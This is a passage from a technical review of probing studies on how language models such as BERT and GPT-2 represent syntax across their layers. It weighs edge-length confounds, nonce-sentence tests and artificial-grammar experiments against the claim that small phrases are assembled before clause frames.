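Niu and colleagues also built a probe, GridLoc, that weights the words at each layer and then weights the layers. Both sets of weights depend on the sentence, whereas a scalar mix uses the same layer weights for every sentence. They trained GridLoc on the ten tasks with 20 random seeds and measured it after each of 30 rounds of training, which gave 600 measurements per task.

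The levels still followed only a weak sequence. The rank correlation was .50 for all ten tasks but only .13 for the syntactic and semantic ones. The preferred layer also varied from sentence to sentence. In the task of detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the standard deviation was 2.2 layers with one seed and 0.8 with another. With this much variation, a half-layer gap between two averages would be hard to interpret unless the comparison used the same sentences and probes.

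The words that received the most weight were much more stable, and they show how some probes solve their tasks. The probe for the subject's number put the most weight on the subject noun, as one would hope, but the probe for the sequence of top constituents relied mainly on the first word or two of the sentence. A sentence that opens with an adverb, for instance, very often continues with a noun phrase and a verb phrase, so the probe can make a good guess from the beginning alone. The rise in top-constituent accuracy at layer 5 is therefore doubtful evidence that BERT has assembled the clause frame there.

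The exception was the task of predicting the depth of the syntax tree, where the probe relied on different kinds of word at different layers. Prepositions received the most weight at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. This is one of the few results in the study that might concern parts of a tree, because prepositions often introduce phrases inside other phrases. But Niu and colleagues say the connection with tree depth is unclear. The weights also show only where this probe found useful information, not when BERT attached a preposition to anything.

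### Dutch and multilingual BERT

Two models tested on Dutch showed roughly the same task sequence found in English. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) compared BERTje, a Dutch BERT model, with a multilingual BERT trained on 104 languages. They tested both on parts of speech, dependency labels, named entities and coreference. The most useful layers were generally 5 to 9 of 12, and they came earlier in the multilingual model on every task.

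As in the English study, the dependency probe was given the head and its dependent phrase and only had to label the relation between them. For "A small child plays", its input would be *plays* and *A small child*. The main comparison is therefore about tasks, not about how trees are assembled.

De Vries and colleagues provide more relevant evidence on parts of speech. They trained a probe on each of the 13 levels (layer 0 and the 12 layers) of both models. For 85 percent of the test words, all 26 probes were right, so the analysis focused on the remaining 1,720. Among these, nouns and proper names became recognisable quickly, while recognition of verbs kept improving for more layers. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognise towards the top.

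The delay for verbs suggests another explanation for BERT's late clause frames. Every macro edge in the direct test has the main verb at one end, while most micro edges join a noun to an article, an adjective or another noun. If BERT identifies some verbs only in later layers, edges that depend on them may appear later even if the model doesn't build from small units to large ones. One could test this by comparing macro edges in sentences whose verbs are unambiguous at layer 0 with those in sentences whose verbs can also be nouns, like *stir*. The effect is probably limited, because the delay applies only to the difficult 15 percent of words.

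Some individual predictions also changed from correct to incorrect and back across the layers. In one sentence, the Dutch word *maar* was a conjunction meaning "but". The probes on multilingual BERT labelled it correctly in the lower layers, incorrectly as an adverb from layer 3 to layer 7, and then correctly again. In another sentence, BERTje's probes first labelled *Duitstalig* ("German-language") correctly as an adjective, then incorrectly as a name at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and correctly again afterwards. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the word's meaning resembles that of a name, which could have caused the errors in the middle layers.

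A scalar mix could have hidden these reversals. They make it more plausible that edges disappear and return in the same way, but nobody appears to have counted how often this happens to macro and micro edges.

### Newer and larger models

BERT's prominence in this section reflects the field as a whole. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, BERT alone accounts for 30 percent of the results, and 69 percent of the articles cover only English. They also find that studies most often locate syntax in the middle layers, but this finding is about syntax in general. If macro edges peaked at layer 8 and micro edges at layer 5 of a 12-layer model, both could count as "middle".

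The gap has been harder to fill because many researchers had moved on from layer-by-layer probing by the time autoregressive models, now the most widely used, came to dominate the research. The number of probing studies on masked models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, a drop that Graichen and colleagues connect with an influential critique of the method.

*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (Gao, Wang and Ding, 2026) reports curves for two recent open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, from structural probes trained on every layer using 3,000 trees from the Penn Treebank. Like the larger surveys of recent models, it scores only the whole tree.

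Their main experiment bears more directly on the order of assembly. They added a side branch to each model that supplies each layer with constituents from a matching height in an automatic parser's tree, so low layers receive small constituents and higher layers receive larger ones. In a simplified tree of the example sentence, layer 1 would receive *a major stir*, layer 2 would receive *The concert* and *caused a major stir*, and all layers from 3 upward would receive the whole sentence. The branch therefore imposes a bottom-up order from outside the model, and for short sentences the sequence finishes in the lowest layers.

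The branch improved the models' grammar. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair, Qwen's accuracy rose from 78.6 to 83.1 percent and Llama's from 80.0 to 84.6 percent. The same kind of further training without the branch raised accuracy only to 80.9 and 80.7 percent. The improvement depended on the trees, since random ones lowered Qwen's score to 74.4 percent. UUAS increased mainly in the lower and upper layers.

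Gao and colleagues chose the schedule because it seemed intuitive, so the improvement doesn't show that Qwen or Llama builds syntax in this order on its own. A useful comparison would reverse the schedule, giving low layers the whole sentence and higher layers its smaller phrases. If the reversed schedule worked just as well, that would show the models can use syntactic structure in either order. If it worked clearly worse, that would be evidence that small phrases are more useful to these models in their lower layers.

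## How distance and word cues can produce a false order

In "The concert caused a major stir", *stir* is one word away from *major* but three words away from *caused*. If the link to *major* becomes readable at a lower layer, BERT may be finishing the phrase before the clause frame, or the link may be readable earlier because *major* is closer. Macro edges tend to be longer than micro edges, and longer edges tend to become readable later. These tendencies could produce the bottom-up result of *Derivational Probing* even if an edge's place in the tree made no difference. This is the most serious objection to that result, and *Derivational Probing* doesn't mention edge length in its list of limitations.

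### Longer edges and later layers

In the newspaper sentences that Vigneaux and colleagues analysed, 90 percent of articles are at most 3 positions from their noun, where adjacent words are 1 position apart. The 90 percent limit is 2 for adjectives, 4 for direct objects and 7 for subjects.

Evidence that long edges appear in later layers goes back to translation models. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) trained classifiers on each layer to name the grammatical relation between two words. At layer 0, accuracy dropped quickly as the words got further apart. Each higher layer did better than the one below it at every distance, and higher layers recovered more of the accuracy lost on distant words.

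*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) suggests a cause, since attention in the model reached furthest in the deepest layers. The article also reports that two tokens have a 42 percent chance of sharing a dependency edge if they are adjacent, 7 percent at a distance of 5 and 2 percent at a distance of 10. A probe that links neighbours by position alone will therefore often be right.

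To see how length could create an order, suppose that edges of length 1, 2 and 3 become readable at layers 2, 4 and 5, whatever their role, and that each edge adds the same gain. These layer numbers are invented, but the lengths are those of the example sentence:

| Edge | Class | Length | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| concert–caused | macro | 1 | 2 |
| caused–stir | macro | 3 | 5 |
| The–concert | micro | 1 | 2 |
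| a–stir | micro | 2 | 4 |
| major–stir | micro | 1 | 2 |

The macro edges have an average of 3.5 and the micro edges an average of 2.7, which looks like bottom-up assembly.

Real gains are unlikely to be equal. Probes often get short edges right at layer 0, so gains are usually larger for long edges, which therefore count for more in the expected layer. If the gains for edges of length 1, 2 and 3 were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the averages would be 4.25 and 3.0, and the gap would grow from 0.8 to 1.25 layers.

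The same invented layers, with equal gains, give a mixed picture for the four example sentences in *Derivational Probing*:

| Sentence | Macro lengths | Micro lengths | Macro average | Micro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concert caused a major stir. | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 1 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| The match ended in a goalless draw. | 1, 1 | 1, 3, 2, 1 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Her parents were music professors. | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
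| The film received positive reviews from critics. | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

In the second sentence, both macro edges join neighbouring words, so length alone would produce a top-down order. Yet BERT's macro structure had the highest expected layer in that group of sentences too. If the example is typical of its group, this is evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. It may not be typical, because Wikipedia subjects often contain further phrases, as in "The final match of the season ended in a draw", where *match* is four words from *ended*. Also, if the scoring included the full stop, its link to the verb would be a long macro edge in every sentence. Measuring the edge lengths in each group would settle this, and it requires only the parsed sentences.

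### Seven tasks, 196 rankings

Slobodkin and colleagues re-examined the order of tasks that Tenney and colleagues had found in BERT, and showed how much length can matter. They calculated expected layers in BERT-base for seven tasks: dependency labels, constituent labels, named entities, semantic roles, coreference, relations between entities, and semantic proto-roles (properties such as whether a participant acts deliberately).

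For every test item, they measured the context length, which is the distance from the first to the last word that the probe has to consider. For a dependency between two single words, this is the length of the edge. They trained each probe on all the data and sorted only the test items by length, into bins of 0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9 or more words.

Dependency labels had a lower expected layer than named entities in every bin. But if all the dependency labels came from the longest bin and all the named entities from the 3–5 bin, dependency labels would appear to come later. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and it can happen whenever two groups contain different mixtures of easy and hard cases.

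Slobodkin and colleagues obtained 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by allowing each task any mixture of lengths. That is a small share of the 5,040 possible orders, and many of the mixtures would never occur in ordinary text. But more realistic adjustments also had large effects. When they gave two tasks the same length distribution, taken from one of the two, the gap between the tasks' expected layers changed by as much as 1.24 layers. For another pair, the gap shrank by 86 percent, or 0.73 layers, and some pairs switched order.

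Effects of this size could matter for macro and micro edges, because a one-layer gap would already be a substantial result in a 12-layer model.

### Two ways to correct for length

Slobodkin and colleagues recommend two remedies. One is the natural direct effect, a measure from causal analysis. It shows how far apart two groups would be if both had the same distribution of lengths. Applied to edges, with the lengths of the micro edges as the standard, it is

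$$\text{NDE} = \sum_c \big[E(\text{macro}, c) - E(\text{micro}, c)\big]\,P(c \mid \text{micro})$$

where $E(\text{macro}, c)$ is the expected layer of macro edges of length $c$, and $P(c \mid \text{micro})$ is the share of micro edges that have that length. A positive value means that macro edges come later than micro edges of the same length.

In the example sentence, two thirds of the micro edges have length 1 and one third have length 2, so the calculation also needs macro edges of length 2. This sentence has none, but other sentences have some, such as were–professors. In the invented model where only length matters, both differences are zero, so the natural direct effect is zero and the apparent bottom-up order disappears.

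The correction can also show an order that the plain averages don't. In every case in the table below, micro edges of lengths 1, 2 and 3 emerge at layers 2, 4 and 5 respectively. Macro edges of the same length emerge at the same layer, one layer later or one layer earlier, depending on the case. The plain gap is the macro average minus the micro average for "The concert caused a major stir".

| Invented model | Macro layers for lengths 1, 2, 3 | Plain gap | Gap at equal length |
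|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 2, 4, 5 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Bottom-up, plus length | 3, 5, 6 | +1.8 | +1 |
| Top-down, plus length | 1, 3, 4 | −0.2 | −1 |

The last row could describe GPT-2. Its expected layers for macro and micro structure are nearly equal, although it was tested on the same sentences as BERT and so on edges of the same lengths. If long edges also emerge later in GPT-2, its macro edges must emerge earlier than micro edges of equal length, and what looks like parallel assembly would be top-down. Vigneaux and colleagues found that probe accuracy falls with edge length in much the same way in both models, but lower accuracy on long edges doesn't prove that they emerge later.

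The other remedy is to compare expected layers separately within each range of lengths, which Slobodkin and colleagues call the controlled effect. They recommend the natural direct effect when a study has to consider several influences at once or when the real distribution of lengths matters. They prefer the controlled effect when a study examines only one influence.

Macro and micro edges should be compared at each length before the results are averaged, because a single average can hide a gap that changes with length. Suppose macro edges appear two layers later than micro edges at length 1 but two layers earlier at length 3. An average weighted by the lengths of micro edges, which are mostly short, would suggest bottom-up assembly, while one weighted by the lengths of mainly long macro edges could suggest the opposite.

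Neither remedy disproves the original observation that macro edges become readable later. But if they do so because they are longer, BERT would be linking nearby words before distant ones, without needing to finish a phrase before attaching it to the verb.

### A length-matched test

A direct test of the objection would go as follows:

1. Train the structural probes on complete sentences, as usual.
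2. Sort the test edges by class and exact length, leaving out lengths at which either class is rare.
3. Calculate a UUAS curve and an expected layer for each combination of class and length.
4. Compare the two classes at each length, resampling whole sentences to estimate the uncertainty of the difference.

Specially written sentences can make the comparison sharper. In "The loud outdoor concert caused a major stir", the added adjectives stretch The–concert to length 3, the same as caused–stir. The sentence now contains a long and a short edge of each class, and the hypotheses make different predictions about which edge emerges first:

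| Edges compared (length) | Bottom-up | Top-down | Parallel, no length effect | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| outdoor–concert (1), concert–caused (1) | outdoor–concert | concert–caused | together | together |
| The–concert (3), caused–stir (3) | The–concert | caused–stir | together | together |
| The–concert (3), concert–caused (1) | The–concert | concert–caused | together | concert–caused |
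| major–stir (1), caused–stir (3) | major–stir | caused–stir | together | major–stir |

The first two rows are the length-matched test. The third is also useful because the bottom-up hypothesis and length predict opposite orders there. If The–concert still emerged before concert–caused, the phrase would come first despite its longer edge. The opposite result would be less decisive, because a strong length effect could produce it even if assembly were bottom-up. The last row resembles many comparisons in ordinary text, where bottom-up assembly and length alone predict the same order.

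Sentences like these can be generated from templates, as Chen and Chin did with their questions. They used an automatic parser to check that the tree distances stayed fixed. The distance between the pronoun and its verb did so in 98.8 percent of their sets of questions. A study of edge length would need a similar check, because a parsing error can move an edge from one class to the other. For GPT-2, the edges should also match in direction, because *The* comes before its head *concert* and *stir* comes after its head *caused*.

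No published study appears to compare macro and micro edges of the same length. Vigneaux and colleagues come closest. They scored each grammatical relation at each length but did not give expected layers.

They did group relations by how similar their scores were at the same lengths, averaging the differences across layers. In BERT-base, subjects, direct objects and prepositions were in the same large group as articles and adjectives. Typical macro and micro relations therefore seem to behave fairly similarly when length is equal, which favours the length explanation. But possessives (Her–parents) and noun compounds (music–professors) were in a different group, and averaging across layers could hide a small but consistent lead for micro edges in the lower ones. The code and data are public, so calculating expected layers for each length would be a manageable next step.

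### Distance, depth and intervening nouns

Matching length may not be enough, because other properties of a sentence also affect structural probes. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested several of these properties with structural and polar probes trained on layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

In English web text, they sorted edges by length, by the depth of the head in the tree, and by how unexpected the two words were to the language model. They also generated 80,000 artificial sentences and scored the edge between a subject and its verb. Four kinds of sentence let them change one property while controlling others:

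| Sentence type | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Added adverbs | The mouse quickly and silently moves. | distance between subject and verb, with no extra noun |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves. | distance and the number of intervening nouns |
| Centre embedding | The cat that the fox chases moves. | depth of the innermost pair (here fox–chases), which stays adjacent |
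| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves. | depth, at a constant distance |

Even without extra nouns, accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points when adverbs moved the verb three words away from its subject. The polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe.

Accuracy also fell with depth. In the web text, a trained probe recovered edges at depth 10 no better than the model's untransformed vectors did. In right-branching sentences, accuracy fell in the middle clauses and rose somewhat in the last one. Where distance and depth would have opposite effects on accuracy, distance had the greater influence. In centre-embedded sentences, the inner pairs are deeper but closer together, and the probes recovered them more accurately than the outer pairs.

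The predictability of the words had little effect on the probe's accuracy. Diego-Simón and colleagues checked this with a statistical model that predicted which edges a probe would get right, and length and depth were again the most informative properties.

Depth and length would bias the apparent order of assembly in opposite directions. Micro edges lie below macro edges in the tree, so a penalty for depth would delay micro edges and make a model look top-down. Depth therefore can't explain BERT's bottom-up result, and may have reduced the gap between the two kinds of edge. A length-matched test should still record depth, because micro edges lie at different levels of the tree.

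Intervening nouns mostly make macro edges harder to recover. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe tended to link the verb to *cat* as well as *mouse*, and wrong trees outnumbered correct ones. Errors were more common when both nouns were singular or both plural, and when the verb did not agree in number with its subject. BERT-large did somewhat better than the autoregressive models.

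Articles and adjectives rarely have another noun between them and their own noun, so a macro edge and a micro edge of the same length may still differ in difficulty. Adverbs would be a better way to lengthen subject–verb edges, because they add distance without adding a competing noun. Trouble with the clause frame can also show up as a missed micro edge. When the probe attached both nouns to the verb, it often got the preposition's link inside the phrase wrong too.

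Despite these weaknesses, the trained probes clearly beat both the untransformed vectors and a baseline of word positions with a little random noise. The preference for nearby words therefore biases the trees but doesn't account for most of what the probes detect.

Diego-Simón and colleagues think that some of this preference comes from training, since most edges in the training text join adjacent words. If so, the probe may also contribute to the delay for long edges. For example, BERT might encode caused–stir at layer 4, but too faintly to outweigh the probe's preference for shorter links until layer 6. Training a second set of probes on sentences with a more even range of edge lengths would show whether the delay shrinks.

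### The variety of heads

The words themselves can also make one class of edge easier to recover. Vigneaux and colleagues found that a probe does worse on relations whose heads are more varied. They measured this variety with a form of entropy that takes similarity between words into account:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of a relation's edges whose head is word $x$, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of words $x$ and $y$, from 0 to 1. Ordinary entropy treats *concert* and *recital* as completely different heads, but this version treats them as nearly the same.

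In BERT-base, this measure, together with the average and spread of logarithmic edge lengths, accounted for 74 percent of the variation in scores among 42 relations. With the other factors held constant, doubling a relation's typical length lowered its score by about 17 percentage points, and each additional bit of variety among its heads lowered it by about 8 points. Variety among dependents had no comparable effect.

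Macro edges all have verbs as heads and micro edges mostly don't, so the two classes may differ in how varied their heads are as well as in length. The calculation by Vigneaux and colleagues uses only the layer with the best trees, so it doesn't show whether varied heads also make an edge appear in a later layer.

### Replacing words with nonsense

A probe may also rely on word meaning. *Caused* and *stir* often occur together in the phrase "cause a stir", so their vectors might be close even if the model had no representation of verbs and objects. If such cues helped one class of edge more than the other, they could change the apparent order. *Derivational Probing* suggests checking for this with nonsense sentences.

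In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) developed such a test. They took English sentences with known trees and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words with suitable endings. In this style, the example could become "The florp caused a blenk skoob". The tree stays the same, but most clues from word meaning are gone. They trained probes on representations of normal text from the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, then tested them on both normal and nonsense sentences.

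One probe learns to predict a whole spanning tree that matches the correct one. Its unlabeled undirected attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of correct tree edges it recovers, fell by an average of 15.4 points on nonsense sentences. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that used only fixed word vectors and word positions.

The standard structural probe did less well. Maudslay and Cotterell measured how closely the ranking of its predicted distances matched the ranking of the true distances, and compared it with a baseline that always chose the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53 percent, from .078 to .037, and RoBERTa's fell by 77 percent. GPT-2 scored .580, slightly below the .584 from linking each word to the next.

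These results show that probes benefit from familiar words, but probably overstate the role of meaning. A word like *florp* is also unfamiliar to the language model, which may not clearly encode whether it is a noun or a verb. Maudslay and Cotterell warn that the drop may also reflect a weakness of the probes, which were trained only on normal text. They would have preferred to train the probes on nonsense sentences as well, but didn't have enough invented words.

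*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) avoids some of these problems by using real words in unlikely combinations. Its method replaces each content word with another that occurs elsewhere with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. Further rules correct details such as the choice between *a* and *an*. The method leaves function words unchanged, unlike the replacement method in the 2022 study of constituents.

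They produced such sentences in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. In a small check of 39 English examples, two annotators judged 78 percent grammatical on average, compared with 36 percent for an older method that ignored dependency relations.

Arps and colleagues then tested probes that predict the head of each word. The English results (in percent of words with the correct head) were:

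| Model | Type | Normal text | Drop on nonsense text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | masked | 74.2 | 3.8 |
| RoBERTa | masked | 70.9 | 3.6 |
| mGPT | autoregressive | 58.9 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 | autoregressive | 53.1 | 3.6 |

Across the five languages, the drop ranged from 3.2 to 7.3 points for multilingual BERT and from 5.4 to 12.6 points for mGPT. The probes kept most of their accuracy when the sentences made no sense. These drops aren't directly comparable with the 15.4-point drop for invented words, because the probes and scores differ, but they suggest that much of that larger drop came from the words being unfamiliar.

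Arps and colleagues also trained probes on every layer of multilingual BERT and mGPT and tested them on normal and nonsense English. However, their scores are for whole trees, and Maudslay and Cotterell report results only for the best layers, so neither study shows whether BERT's macro edges still emerge later than its micro edges when word cues are removed.

Repeating *Derivational Probing* on nonsense sentences would be a useful check, but the micro and macro edges would lose different amounts of information. In "The florp caused a blenk skoob", the articles still signal that a noun will follow, which helps the probe recover two of the three micro edges. The macro edges lose more of their cues, so they might emerge even later for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would leave out the articles and use pairs like *major–stir* and *concert–caused*, both of which join neighbouring content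 words.

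## Models trained on artificial grammars

In studies of English, the correct tree depends on an annotator or an automatic parser, and nobody knows how good the best possible prediction of a hidden word would be. A better probe can't fix either problem. With an artificial grammar, researchers write the rules, generate strings from them, and train a transformer on the strings without showing it the rules or the trees. They therefore know the tree behind every string, and they can calculate the best possible prediction and compare the model's with it. Since the symbols have no meaning, a probe also can't rely on familiar word pairs such as *cause* and *stir*.

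In these models, small phrases can generally be decoded from lower layers than large ones. The upper layers may then carry information back down the syntax tree, but the evidence for that is less direct.

### Grammars with probabilities

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing one symbol with several others. The process starts from a root symbol and ends when only terminal symbols, the counterparts of words, are left. The symbols that get replaced, called nonterminals, correspond to phrases, and the record of the replacements is the tree. A probabilistic context-free grammar also gives each rule a probability, and the probabilities of the rules for each nonterminal add up to one. As *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) explains, such a grammar defines a probability for every string and allows symbols to depend on each other at any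 distance.

Here is a small invented grammar with the root S, the phrases X and Y, and the terminals *a*, *b* and *c*:

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| S → X c | 1/2 |
| S → c Y | 1/2 |
| X → a b | 1/2 |
| X → b a | 1/2 |
| Y → b a | 3/4 |
| Y → b c | 1/4 |

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of the rules that produce it. The string *abc* comes from S → X c and X → a b, so its probability is 1/4. The grammar produces three other strings: *bac* (1/4), *cba* (3/8) and *cbc* (1/8).

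The correct tree for *abc* is ((a b) c). The last two symbols also match the rule Y → b c, but a Y always follows a *c*, and here *bc* follows *a*. This Y is a false phrase, which fits locally but not in the string as a whole. *A major* in "The concert caused a major stir" is a similar case.

### The inside pass and the outside pass

The standard method for such grammars is the inside-outside algorithm, which dates from 1979. Its inside pass works upward from the terminals. For each nonterminal *A* and each stretch of the string from position *i* to position *j*, it calculates the probability that *A* expands into exactly that stretch:

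$$\alpha(A,i,j)=\sum_{B,C}\sum_{k=i}^{j-1}P(A\to BC)\,\alpha(B,i,k)\,\alpha(C,k+1,j)$$

Here *k* is the position where the stretch splits into two parts. A terminal has an inside probability of 1 at a position where it occurs and 0 elsewhere. For *abc*, the pass goes as follows:

1. For the stretch *ab*, X gets 1/2.
2. For the stretch *bc*, Y gets 1/4.
3. For the whole string, S → X c contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. S → c Y contributes nothing, because the first symbol is not *c*.

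The false Y still has an inside probability of 1/4 at the end, because this number depends only on the symbols inside the stretch.

The outside pass works downward from the root and calculates the probability of everything around a phrase:

$$\beta(A,i,j)=\sum_{B,C}\sum_{k<i}P(B\to CA)\,\alpha(C,k,i-1)\,\beta(B,k,j)+\sum_{B,C}\sum_{k>j}P(B\to AC)\,\alpha(C,j+1,k)\,\beta(B,i,k)$$

A phrase's outside probability is its parent's outside probability times the probability of the rule times the inside probability of its sibling. The two sums cover siblings on the left and on the right. The root's outside probability is 1. X gets 1 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, because its sibling *c* is in place. Y gets 0, because its sibling would have to be a *c* at the start.

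Multiplying the two numbers and dividing by the probability of the string gives the probability that a phrase belongs to the tree:

| Stretch | Phrase | Inside | Outside | Probability that it is in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | X | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| bc | Y | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| abc | S | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

The outside pass also predicts hidden symbols. Suppose the last symbol of *abc* is missing. Someone who saw only the *b* before the gap would have to guess between *a* and *c*, which are equally likely after a *b* in second position. The outside pass gives the last position 1/4 for *c*, through X, and 0 for *a*, which could only come from the impossible Y, so the missing symbol must be *c*. If the string began with *c* instead, Y would be the only option, and the last symbol would be *a* with probability 3/4.

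Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues proved that no method predicts masked words in text from a probabilistic context-free grammar better than the inside-outside algorithm (*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, 2023). Training a model to predict masked words therefore favors learning something equivalent. If the model ran the algorithm in the textbook order, probes would find small phrases first and large ones later, and false phrases would disappear only in the upper layers. But the proof concerns only the final prediction, which a network can reach in other ways.

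### Traces of the algorithm in trained models

To test whether trained models compute anything similar, Zhao and colleagues generated text from a Penn Treebank grammar and trained several RoBERTa-style masked models on it. They then reconstructed constituent trees from the models' vectors. A linear probe on the best layer of a 12-layer model reached an F1 score of 71.3. The inside-outside algorithm, which is given the grammar, reached 81.6, and probes on layer 0 scored below 41.

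They also trained probes to predict how likely a stretch of words is to be a phrase, using only the last-layer vectors of its first and last words. The predictions of a small neural probe correlated with the algorithm's probabilities at .93 for two-word stretches and .77 for ten-word stretches. For a linear probe, the correlations were .88 and .51, so the vectors contain information about long phrases, but not in a simple form.

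This is good evidence that the models compute similar quantities. It says little about their order, because the target combines the inside and outside probabilities and a probe for it can't separate the two passes. The layer-by-layer results for trees are more informative. The linear probe's basic task was to predict whether the tree gets deeper or shallower from one pair of neighbouring words to the next, and its accuracy rose quickly:

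| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on trees (%) | 60.6 | 76.0 | 78.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 79.9 |
| Accuracy on random labels (%) | 75.8 | 67.7 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 60.8 |

The second row is a control in which every word has a fixed random label, so the probe only has to recognise the word. The probe does better on these labels than on trees at layer 0, but worse from layer 1 on. Nearly 80 percent of the improvement on trees comes at layer 1, and a model with only three layers produced trees almost as good as those of the 12-layer model (F1 of 70.0). A strict bottom-up pass through a 25-word sentence, one phrase length at a time, could not finish that early, so the trained models must be using shortcuts.

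Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for the same computation in autoregressive models. They considered English grammars too easy, so they designed harder ones, with seven-level trees and strings of up to 729 symbols. The five hardest grammars have only three terminal symbols, so almost any short substring can belong to several phrases.

After training, a 12-layer GPT-2 usually completed such strings correctly. Linear probes on its last layer recovered which phrases each symbol belongs to. In the hardest grammar, the probes were 86 percent accurate for the large phrases just below the root, or 94 percent when the model used a more modern way of encoding position. For a random network, accuracy was 69 percent. The information about a phrase sits at or next to its last symbol, which is where a left-to-right model has first seen the whole phrase.

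Attention also followed the structure. The last symbol of a phrase attended strongly to the last symbol of the neighbouring phrase, the position a parser would need to use to join the two. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a generating model needs a second calculation, similar to the outside pass, to determine which symbols can come next. This calculation requires attention between the ends of phrases at different levels, which they also found.

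One of their comparisons weakens the argument from attention. They trained a variant in which each head averages over a fixed number of preceding symbols, whatever those symbols are. On the hardest grammar, the large phrases could be read from its vectors about as well as from those of the better GPT-2 variants (93.5 percent). Phrases can therefore become readable in a model whose attention can't adjust to phrase boundaries.

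Allen-Zhu and Li report that information about phrases emerges gradually across the layers, level by level. They also trained DeBERTa, a masked model, and found it weaker at the top of the tree. On the hardest grammar, it identified the smallest phrases perfectly but the largest with only 77.5 percent accuracy. They think a masked model can usually restore a symbol from the 20 or so around it, so the rest of the tree adds little. In strings of several hundred symbols, a window that small misses most of the top of the tree. An English sentence often fits within such a window, so this probably doesn't explain why BERT's clause frames come late.

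### One level of the tree per layer

The clearest bottom-up result for masked models comes from much shorter strings. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) used a grammar in which every symbol splits into two, four times over. Every string therefore has 16 symbols and the same tree shape, and only the labels vary. Each pair of symbols has only one possible parent, so a complete string determines its tree. When the tree shape is fixed, the inside-outside algorithm simplifies to belief propagation, which passes messages up the tree and then down.

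They could also cut the tree at a chosen level. Phrases below the cut form as usual, but the branches above it depend only on the root, not on each other. With a cut at level 2, for example, the 16 symbols fall into four blocks of four, and only symbols in the same block remain closely related. Models for cut and uncut trees are trained on strings of the same length, so differences between the models must come from the structure.

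The models had four layers with one attention head each and learned to restore one masked symbol per string. Their predicted probabilities closely matched those of belief propagation, and still correlated strongly with them on random strings unlike the training data. With uncut trees, attention joined neighbours in the first layer and larger blocks in later ones. When the cut left only pairs intact, attention concentrated on pairs. When the cut removed all levels, attention was almost uniform.

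Garnier-Brun and colleagues then trained probes to identify a symbol's ancestors, the phrases above it, from that symbol's vector alone. Probes on layer 1 identified the parent accurately, probes on layer 2 also identified the grandparent, and so on, with lower accuracy for ancestors further up the tree. The probes were small neural networks, which might have worked out some of the tree themselves. But if they had worked out all of it, they would have been equally accurate at every layer, and they were not. The same order appeared when the researchers trained the probes on only the first and last positions and tested them on all 16.

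The layers match the levels exactly partly because the researchers gave the model as many layers as the tree has levels. In the related task of naming the root, three layers did about as well as four when there was enough training data, so one layer can evidently handle more than one level.

The length objection also applies here, because each step up the tree doubles the size of the phrase, so "small phrases first" and "nearby symbols first" predict the same result. Cutting the tree shows that attention depends on structure, but it doesn't separate the height of a phrase from its length. Separating them would require a grammar with some long phrases near the bottom of the tree and some short ones near the top.

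*How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) found a similar order in autoregressive models. Early layers collected local patterns, and later layers combined them into a compact summary for predicting the next symbol. According to Parley, these experiments also used a single tree shape.

The models of Zhou and colleagues have the same left-to-right mask as GPT-2, so the mask alone doesn't prevent a bottom-up order. This matters for interpreting GPT-2's nearly equal expected layers in English, where word order may still allow the mask to hide such an order. The studies also measure different things, since label probes test for a phrase's category and structural probes test for links between words.

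### How many layers parsing requires

Several researchers have worked out by hand how a transformer could parse. Their constructions differ greatly, and they show what a transformer can do with a given number of layers.

Zhao and colleagues assign one layer to each phrase length. The lower half of the network runs the inside pass, from short phrases to long ones, and the upper half runs the outside pass in the opposite direction. A string of *L* symbols needs 2*L* − 1 layers. For the English grammar, which has 1,600 nonterminals, the network would also need about 1,600 attention heads in each layer, compared with 12 in BERT. Calculating probabilities for only the 20 most frequent phrase types, and compressing those, reduces the number of heads per layer to 15. The F1 score of the resulting trees falls from 78.8 to 71.3, but the number of layers stays about the same.

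Belief propagation on a fixed tree is faster because it handles a whole level at once. Going up and down a tree with *d* levels would normally take 2*d* layers, but Garnier-Brun and colleagues show that *d* layers are enough, because a transformer can prepare the downward result on the way up. The extra memory this requires in each symbol's vector grows with the square of the number of different symbols.

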